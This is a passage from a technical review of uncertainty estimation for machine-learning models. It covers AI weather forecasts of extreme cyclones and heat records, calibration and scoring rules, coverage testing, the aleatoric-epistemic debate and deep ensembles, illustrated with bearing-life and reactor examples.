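Neither a range check nor the hull can detect a change in something that is not an input. All the public measurements come from tubes heated evenly along their length, while the heating of a real fuel rod varies from bottom to top. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power for Phase II* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) describes 651 measurements with even heating and 888 with uneven heating, collected for the second phase of the benchmark. A neural network the team trained on the evenly heated tubes predicted held-out measurements of the same kind quite accurately but did much worse on the unevenly heated tubes, even though its five inputs were the same. The look-up table's error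 also rose, from about 20% to 36%, despite a correction for uneven heating. The error of one traditional formula rose from 27% to 74%.

### Cyclones withheld from training

Extrapolation can be tested on a much larger scale with weather models than with reactor experiments. Weather forecasts also guide protective action, such as evacuations and heat warnings, so the unsafe error is to forecast milder weather than occurs. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeat the step to forecast later days.

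In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

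The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 storms in these data are below 970 hPa. When it started from a storm that had passed the 988 hPa threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. Sun and colleagues used each version to make 255 forecasts of the storm, running its five trained models from 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressure. The forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones all stayed above 980 hPa, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

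Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

A check on the range of pressures would have missed it too, because the training data still had many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and learning about storms outside the tropics did not help the model with tropical cyclones.

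Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong storms from the training data, the model still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it did about as well as the model trained on the full data for 3 of 13 storms. The model's success therefore depended on whether its training data included storms that develop in a similar way, which is hard to check from the range of any single variable.

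Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little compute to train. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same basic way.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues studied real record-breaking weather instead of removing training data. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A record was any value more extreme than all the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave counts many times because it covers many places and times.

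The AI models usually had smaller errors than the physical model across all the weather of 2020, but the physical model was more accurate for record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

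Two replies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues). Both point out that the three AI models each give a single forecast, and that training on squared error makes this forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Even the best possible average will be too mild for the days that turn out to be extreme.

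To see why, let M be an ideal forecast of this kind for how far the temperature will depart from normal. The actual departure is Y = M + U, where U is the part that nobody can predict. If M and U are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average forecast for days with an actual departure of y is:

E[M | Y = y] = y × Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(U))

If the forecast captures 90% of the variance, days that turn out 10 degrees above normal had an average forecast of 9 degrees above normal, and days that turn out 15 degrees above had an average forecast of 13.5. The shortfall grows linearly with the departure from normal, even though no other forecast could have a lower mean squared error. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate.

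Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. To avoid choosing cases by their outcome, they also compared the physical model and GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. The physical model still did better.

But the comparison also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and the physical model against ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5 and then all of them against the operational analysis. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and the physical model had smaller errors against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, the physical model did better with either reference, so the evidence against the AI models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

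Another way to make the comparison fairer is to recalibrate every model's single forecasts in the same way and then measure how much information they contain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does this and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative about extremes in most settings. The ranking is much the same at record thresholds. However, the forecasts are recalibrated on the same cases used to score them, so Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that forecasters can't assume the same gain on future records.

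### Ensemble forecasts of records

Both replies also test newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from which a forecaster can estimate the probability of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. The table shows the improvement over the physical ensemble at the record threshold, with ERA5 as the reference.

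| Record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% | 2 to 10% |
| Cold | 34 to 41% | 9 to 17% |

The results for wind were again less favourable to the AI models. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physical one at the record threshold, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the physical ensemble when forecasting two days ahead. At longer lead times, two of the three better ensembles lost their advantage for winds far beyond the record.

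For heat at least two standard deviations above the old record, the AI ensembles' advantage two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62%. The standard deviation here measures how much the highest temperature for that place and calendar month varies from year to year. Much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases were that hot, and on those, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physical one. Fewer false alarms make warnings more credible, but they don't protect people from heat that the forecast misses. When cold broke the old record by the same margin, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physical one.

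Wessel and colleagues counted how many heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The share was between 39 and 45% for the physical ensemble and between 9 and 21% for two AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to between 9 and 16%. This suggests that it missed so many records mainly because its forecasts were too cool or too close together, which is fairly easy to fix. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes after the correction.

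The AI ensembles missed 50 to 52% of the heat records measured at weather stations, and the physical ensemble missed 62 to 63%. This is probably partly because a station can be hotter than the average of the surrounding grid cell. Even so, an emergency planner who treated the hottest AI forecast as an upper limit would have been wrong about half the time when a station broke its record.

These records are also a weaker test of extrapolation than they may seem. Wessel and colleagues define a record relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but one of their two AI models, WeatherNext 2, had training data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the 2022 records may therefore fall within the range of its training data. Heat that is new in London may also resemble heat that the model has learned about from another region, much as FourCastNet could use cyclones from another ocean.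 Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. The two replies give good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast local heat records, but not that they can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data.

### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by the probability density it gave to the storm's actual location. Of the 2025 storms, 41 had enough usable forecasts from every model. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90% of those 41, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%.

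Both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble's average peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI ensembles' uncertainty estimates were also miscalibrated. Officials can use a forecast like this to decide which coast to evacuate, but they may choose shelters that are not strong enough if they rely on its wind speeds.

The track results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, even when the cyclone is. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones also predicted tracks well and failed only on intensity. FGN's training data did include strong cyclones, so its success doesn't show how it would perform if trained without them.

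The weak winds also don't prove that FGN can't extrapolate, because FGN and GenCast may have learned to reproduce winds that were too weak in their training data. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, and the two models' winds remained close to those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's operational analysis. Smoothing is another possible cause. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, found that single-forecast AI models were highly accurate over ten days but smoothed the weather unrealistically.

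*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather is an older model that gives a single forecast, so newer ensembles may do better on such storms.

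### Using a learned model to find extremes

A learned model that gets extremes wrong can still help a physical model find them. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) show this for heat waves. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a fairly simple climate simulation. The simulation needed so little computing that they could run it 50,000 times as a reference. Used alone to generate summers, the AI model misjudged how often week-long heat waves occurred, even those expected about once a decade.

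They then used it only to guide 400 runs of the physical simulation. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast how hot each run was likely to become. An algorithm duplicated the promising runs, stopped others, and adjusted the probabilities to account for this selection. The resulting estimates agreed with the reference even for heat waves expected once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs gave reliable estimates only for those expected about once in 50 years or more often.

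The physical simulation computed every heat wave in the final results. A bad forecast from the AI model could therefore waste computing time or make the estimated probabilities noisier, but it did not bias them. They still depend on how well the physical simulation represents the real climate, which the experiment did not test.

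## What makes an uncertainty estimate trustworthy

A single outcome rarely shows that an uncertainty estimate was wrong, even when it shows that the prediction was. Suppose the bearing from the earlier example, which had a 95% interval of 105 to 135 weeks, fails in week 100. It may be one of the 5% of cases expected to fall outside the interval. Engineers therefore have to judge uncertainty estimates over many cases.

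### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval or on the safe side of the stated bound. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level. For example, 50% intervals contain 50% of the true values, and 90% intervals contain 90%. Sharpness is how narrow the stated ranges are, regardless of whether they contain the true value.

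Accuracy, the closeness of the central prediction to the truth, is separate from calibration. A model with large errors can be well calibrated if its stated uncertainty is equally large, and an accurate model can be overconfident. Furlong and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network models on 7,350 measurements of dryout. Ensembles of 20 ordinary networks had mean errors of 1.8 to 1.9%, while Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight, had mean errors of 2.8 to 2.9%. The Bayesian networks were nevertheless better calibrated. Nemani and colleagues describe an earlier finding that classification networks can keep getting more accurate during training while their stated probabilities get worse.

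### How to draw a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an engineer takes test cases that played no part in training and divides each error by the standard deviation that the model gave for that case:

z = (y − μ) / σ

Here y is the true value, μ the predicted mean and σ the stated standard deviation. For the bearing above, σ is 7.65 weeks, so failure in week 100 gives z = −20 / 7.65 = −2.6. If the stated distributions are normal and correct, the z values follow a standard normal distribution.

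The engineer then picks a confidence level, such as 50%. Half of a standard normal distribution lies between −0.674 and 0.674, so about half of the z values should fall in that range. The height of the curve at 50% is the share of z values that actually fall there. Repeating this for levels from 0 to 100% produces the whole curve, which follows the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The table shows the result for the bearing model if the true standard deviation is 20 weeks.

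| Stated confidence | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bearings inside the interval | 20% | 38% | 47% | 55% | 68% |

This curve runs below the diagonal because the model is overconfident. An underconfident model's intervals are too wide, so its curve runs above the diagonal.

The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is zero for perfect calibration and at most 0.5, and it is 0.27 for the bearing model. The area has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from excessive caution. A model that overstated the standard deviation by the same factor (52 weeks instead of 20) would also score 0.27.

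Furlong and colleagues draw the curve differently, comparing the share of z values below each threshold with the share expected from a normal distribution. An overconfident model's curve is then above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and the bearing model's area would be only 0.13. Areas can therefore be compared only between curves drawn the same way.

Their ensemble without a physical formula had an area of 0.068 with 7,350 training measurements and 0.113 with nine. With nine measurements, the whole curve was above the diagonal, which they interpret as underconfidence. But if they used signed errors, as their description suggests, overly wide uncertainty estimates alone would put the left half of the curve below the diagonal, so the predictions may also have been mostly too high or mostly too low.

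### Scoring the whole distribution

A calibrated model can still be of little use. A model that gives every bearing the full spread of lifetimes in the plant's records is calibrated as long as future bearings resemble past ones, but it can't identify which bearings are likely to fail early. Scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that a scoring rule is proper if the expected score is best when the stated distribution is the true one, so developers can't improve the expected score by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty.

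The negative log-likelihood is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the model gave to the true value. For a normal distribution it is:

NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term penalises wide distributions, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated standard deviation.

The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome:

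CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the value is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least the true value and 0 otherwise. For a normal distribution, with Φ its standard cumulative distribution and φ its standard density, the integral is:

CRPS = σ (z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π)

This score has the same units as the predicted quantity, and it equals the absolute error when the model gives a single value with no spread. It improves when the model puts probability close to the outcome, while the log-likelihood depends only on the density at the outcome.

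Lower values are better for both. The table compares stated standard deviations of 7.65 and 20 weeks for a bearing with a predicted life of 120 weeks.

| Outcome | NLL, 7.65 weeks | NLL, 20 weeks | CRPS, 7.65 weeks | CRPS, 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in week 120 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Fails in week 80 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average, if the true standard deviation is 20 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

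The narrower distribution scores better when the prediction is exactly right but worse on average. The log-likelihood penalises confident errors more heavily than the CRPS does, because its penalty grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error. A few extreme cases therefore affect the CRPS less, but the CRPS can also understate a dangerous fault. Here the overconfident model's CRPS is only 13% worse, even though following its replacement date raises the risk of early failure from 1% to 19%.

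Like the mean squared error, neither score considers which direction of error is unsafe.

### Good coverage, poor protection

Suppose 950 of a plant's 1,000 bearings last between 80 and 160 weeks, and the other 50 have a faulty seal and fail before 80 weeks. A model that gives every bearing an interval of 80 to 160 weeks has 95% coverage, but it doesn't help anyone find the 50 faulty ones.

Nemani and colleagues describe a test that exposes this problem. The engineer removes the test cases with the highest stated uncertainty, a few at a time, and recalculates the average error of the rest. If the uncertainty estimates identify the risky predictions, the error falls steadily. With a constant interval, the engineer can only remove cases at random, which leaves the error about the same. A constant interval is appropriate only if errors scatter equally everywhere, which is not true of critical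 heat flux.

An uncertainty interval whose width varies can still be unreliable under the conditions that matter most. The invented figures below are for a model that predicts critical heat flux in a system where fuel is most likely to overheat at low flow.

| Condition | Test cases | True value inside the 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 9,800 | 9,400 | 95.9% |
| Low flow | 200 | 100 | 50% |
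| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Coverage for a given set of conditions is called conditional coverage, and Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee it for every possible input without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from held-out errors, normally guarantees only marginal coverage.

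Engineers can still check coverage separately in a few regimes. Twenty low-flow cases would be enough to reveal this model's poor coverage, since about 10 would fall outside the interval when only one should. A random sample of 100 cases would contain only about two at low flow, so engineers have to collect such cases deliberately. It is also best to define the regimes before seeing the results, because a search through enough groups will find one that has poor coverage just by chance.

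An interval can also have the right coverage even though nearly all the misses fall on one side. Suppose a model predicts bearing lives that are 10 weeks too long on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5.8 weeks. If the stated standard deviation is 10 weeks, the 95% interval extends 19.6 weeks either side of the prediction and contains about 95% of the true lives. But virtually every miss is a bearing that fails before the interval begins. A plant that uses the lower end of the interval as its replacement date would expect 2.5% of bearings to fail before they are replaced, but about 5% would.

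The normalised errors show this fault because their mean is −1 instead of 0. A one-sided calibration curve, which plots the share of true values below each stated percentile, also shows it. Half of the bearings should fail before the predicted week, but about 96% do.

### Checking a failure rate of one in a thousand

Suppose a supplier claims that no more than one bearing in 1,000 will fail before the model's lower bound. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, the engineer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

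n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 cases without a failure, or roughly 3/p. (The same formula gives the 59 winners in Ma and Zhao's audit, where p was 5%.) If one bearing fails early, the required number rises to about 4,740.

A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000.

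Few engineering datasets are large enough to show that an uncertainty bound rarely fails. The critical heat flux models in the CTF code had 1,216 held-out tube measurements. Even if a bound held for all of them, that would only support a claim that it fails in less than about one case in 400. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases, and if the claim concerns a regime that makes up 2% of cases, a random sample needs about 150,000 cases to include that many. Repeated readings from the same bearing don't count as independent cases.

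Calculating the rare-failure bound from a 95% interval avoids the large test but requires assuming a shape for the error distribution. For example, errors may follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. If a model's 95% interval has correct coverage, a 99.9% interval calculated from it by assuming a normal distribution will miss 1.3% of cases, 13 times the stated rate.

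### Calibration under new conditions

Even 3,000 successes support a claim only about cases like the ones in the test. Haußmann and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example comparing a Gaussian process (a probabilistic model that returns a mean and a variance at every input), conformal prediction, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble trained to keep its members different. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the range of the training data, but clearly departed from it when the test included points outside that range. Without nearby data, the width of an interval depends mainly on the method's assumptions.

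Nemani and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on eight noisy measurements of a sine curve. On 100 test points between −5 and 5, its 90% intervals contained 95% of the values, so it was slightly underconfident. When they spread the 100 test points between −15 and 15, many more of them were far from the training data, and the model became more overconfident. They attribute this to the stated uncertainty, which stops growing at some distance from the data while the error may keep growing.

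### The dispute over separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about new conditions is largely epistemic. If engineers could reliably estimate epistemic uncertainty separately from other kinds, they could use it to detect when a past calibration test no longer applies, but researchers disagree about whether it can be measured separately.

For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a bearing will fail this month, the usual method uses entropy:

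H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and highest, at 0.69, when the probability is 50%. In an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions measures the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two measures the epistemic part. The uncertainty counts as entirely aleatoric if two models both give a 50% chance of failure, and as entirely epistemic if one gives 0% and the other 100%.

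Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this measure can contradict the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. In the earlier motor example, the readings stop at load setting 4 and fit a temperature rise of either 22 or 28 degrees at setting 6, depending on the fan. Only a reading beyond 4 can settle which. The entropy measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic even though more data of the same kind can't reduce it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from the kind that only a different source of data removes. For critical heat flux, more tests on evenly heated tubes may do little to reduce the uncertainty about unevenly heated fuel rods.

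*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. One of these quantities, the entropy difference, is only an estimate of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that when a small ensemble is confident, the entropy formula counts most of its uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever the true source. Suppose four models give a zero chance of failure and a fifth gives 1%. The total uncertainty is 0.0144, of which 0.0112 counts as aleatoric and only 0.0032, or 22%, as epistemic. No other set of five yes-or-no predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic share. In their tests on image classifiers, the epistemic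 share fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose when they added ensemble members. This limit does not apply to the variance formula that engineers use for continuous quantities such as remaining life.

Experiments have also cast doubt on whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet photographs and found none that gave two separate estimates in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes results in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did.

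Other work has had more success. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from the variance of an ensemble and learns aleatoric uncertainty separately. The epistemic estimate helped identify wrong predictions, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions and reflected ambiguity in the input. This is evidence that the two estimates carry different information, but it doesn't show that either is the right size.

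*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Peale and Wieder, 2024) presents a method which guarantees that the aleatoric estimate matches the real aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all the cases that receive the same prediction. The method needs several independent labels for each input.

Engineers can get similar data by repeating a test under the same conditions. If two readings y₁ and y₂ have the same true mean and independent noise of variance σ², the mean cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

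E[(y₁ − y₂)²] = 2σ²

Half the average squared difference between the results of pairs of repeated tests estimates the aleatoric variance without using the model. Repeats on one test rig share any error in its instruments, so this estimate misses that error. A bearing can fail only once, so repeated failure tests need different bearings, and the estimate counts differences between those bearings as aleatoric.

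That choice illustrates an intermediate position. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or a larger model. In their experiments, networks with only one or two hidden units stayed too uncertain even with more data, so the excess looked aleatoric, but wider networks removed it. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For bearings, a lubricant sensor might do this. Alamri and colleagues also report that Sale and colleagues defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, attributing its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

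The critics have the stronger case against relying on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for safety. Engineers can check the total uncertainty against outcomes, but checking the split requires repeated tests or other extra evidence. The split can still suggest which test to run next, but a low epistemic estimate alone doesn't justify reducing the safety margin under new conditions.

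## Ensembles of models

A simple way to estimate a neural network's epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes such ensembles as the de facto gold standard in deep learning. Their main weakness is that networks trained in the same way can all give the same wrong answer.

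### How a deep ensemble works

Most later work follows a method known as a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out:

1. Build a network with two outputs for each input, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ².
2. Give the network random starting weights and train it on all the training data, in random order, by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
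3. Repeat this with new random weights until there are M networks. The recommended default is five.
4. For a new input, treat the M predicted distributions as equally likely. Then replace this mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

Random starting weights and data order are usually enough to make the networks differ. An older method is to train each network on a random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made performance worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

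The mean and variance of the mixture are:

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

This is the law of total variance again, with the M networks representing the plausible values of the parameters. The first term of the variance is the average noise that the networks predict, which engineers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the spread of their mean predictions, which engineers interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

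Suppose five networks predict that a bearing will last 98, 101, 103, 99 and 104 weeks, each with a noise variance of 16. The mean is 101 weeks. The squared deviations from it are 9, 0, 4, 4 and 9, which average 5.2. The total variance is 16 + 5.2 = 21.2, so the standard deviation is about 4.6 weeks.

Suppose all five networks also overestimate the life by 15 weeks, perhaps because their training data came from plants with a better lubricant. They predict 113, 116, 118, 114 and 119 weeks. The mean rises to 116, but the deviations from it are the same as before, so the standard deviation is still 4.6 weeks. A plant that accepts a 1% risk of early failure would replace the bearing after 116 − 2.326 × 4.6 = 105.3 weeks. If such bearings really last 101 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 4, about 86% of them fail before the plant replaces them.

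This follows from what the spread measures. For any true value y:

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² − (μ* − y)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The spread equals the reduction in squared error from averaging the networks. With the shared error, the five predictions have an average squared error of 230.2 relative to the true mean of 101, and the ensemble's prediction has a squared error of 225. The spread is the difference, 5.2, and is unaffected by the remaining 225.

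### The safety argument

The argument for relying on an ensemble is that its networks should disagree more where their errors are larger. Plentiful training data force the networks towards the same answer, but where data are scarce, their random starting weights lead them to different answers, and so to different errors. An engineer can therefore treat a large disagreement as a warning.

Engineers usually also want to accept a prediction because the networks agree. That requires the stronger assumption that the networks are rarely wrong together.

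Networks sometimes make the same errors where data are scarce. Wu and colleagues list five sources of error in learned models: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an imperfect model and the randomness of training. A deep ensemble deliberately varies only the last of these.

Shared training data can lead every member of an ensemble to make the same mistake. For example, the five FourCastNet models trained on data without strong tropical cyclones all greatly underestimated the strength of Hurricane Lee.

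A shared architecture can have the same effect. In the extreme case of the straight line fitted to the motor's temperature readings, least squares has only one best line, so five training runs produce the same line and their predictions agree at every load. Neural networks are more flexible, but Nemani and colleagues found a similar problem with them. They trained an ensemble on 800 points in two separate clusters, then gave it 200 points far from both, and it assigned these points low uncertainty. Its uncertainty depended more on how close a point was to an imaginary boundary between the clusters than on how far it was from the data.

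Some ensembles also share part of the network. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), three models that predict how an environment will change all use one frozen encoder, the part of a network that turns raw inputs into features. If an encoder discards the difference between two situations, no model built on it can respond to that difference. According to the paper, models that learn their own encoders may behave differently. The three models also had only about 5% of the training of the released model.

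Missing physics is harder to fix by varying the networks. In the motor example, the readings stop at the load where the fan may reach its top speed. If it does, any model that continues the earlier trend underestimates the temperature at higher loads. Mixing architectures would help only if one of them happened to predict a steeper rise. Engineers can instead build a physical formula into every member, as Furlong and colleagues do for critical heat flux. The members then share any error in the formula that they don't correct.

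### Does disagreement rise with error?

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that predicted the air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface. They trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars.

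Points with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. But the disagreement was much too small, so intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained only 66 to 68%.

The five networks probably shared most of their error. If they had made independent errors around the truth, the error of their average prediction would have been less than half their typical spread. But on new fastbacks, the root-mean-square ratio of error to spread was about 3. Random noise can't explain the gap, because these simulations give the same result every time for the same car.

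Tangsali and colleagues then multiplied the ensemble's spread by factors of 2.6 to 3.4, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. This raised coverage to about 95% for all three body styles, and the corrected ensemble kept its coverage on unfamiliar cars better than the two methods they compared it with. The spread can therefore be useful even when it is far too small, as long as the error the models share stays roughly proportional to it.

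The ratio of pressure error to disagreement changed somewhat on estate cars, where the error was 35% larger than on fastbacks but the disagreement was only 11% larger. A correction factor fitted on fastbacks can't fix this, because it multiplies the disagreement by the same amount for every body style.

Averaging also did not improve the predicted drag of estate cars. One network had an error of 9.7%, and the average of all five had 9.9%. Tangsali and colleagues point out that an uncertainty score that varies from car to car cannot rank error that comes from a bias shared by all the drag predictions.

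### Warnings and false reassurance

The same study tested whether average disagreement could separate unfamiliar cars from fastbacks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 for estate cars but only 0.56 for notchbacks. The poor separation of notchbacks mattered little here, because the pressure error was only 4% larger on them than on fastbacks.

Networks in an ensemble can also agree and be wrong, which is the more dangerous failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) shows this with simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, which varied the thickness of the beam's two parts. Ten networks learned from 85 simulations to predict how far the beam would deform. Chavare then checked their predictions for one point on the beam's front face, at 101 moments in each of five new simulations.

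A band of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain the true position at about 95% of these moments, but on average it did so at 42%. In two of the five simulations, coverage was only 5% and 6%. In those two, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly, with bands averaging 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide, but they all made the same systematic error.

In the other three simulations, the predictions of the tenth network, which had trained poorly, differed from the rest. This widened the band to 10–11 mm and raised coverage to 65–67%. The average error was also larger in these simulations, at 3.0–3.6% compared with 2.4–2.5%. Disagreement was therefore higher where the error was higher, but much of it came from one failed training run.

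Five simulations of a single part are enough to show that close agreement among ten networks does not guarantee a small error, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens. A large disagreement is still a good reason to run a test or a full simulation.

### Monte Carlo dropout and other cheaper variants

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, to train and to use. Engineers can run the networks in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread of predictions. For M independent, normally distributed predictions, the relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35% for five networks and 16% for 20.

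Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout, a technique developed to reduce overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network makes predictions. The engineer runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 or 50 times and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Nemani and colleagues report that Monte Carlo dropout has been by far the most widely used uncertainty method for neural networks that predict equipment life, because it is intuitive and needs only small changes to an existing network.

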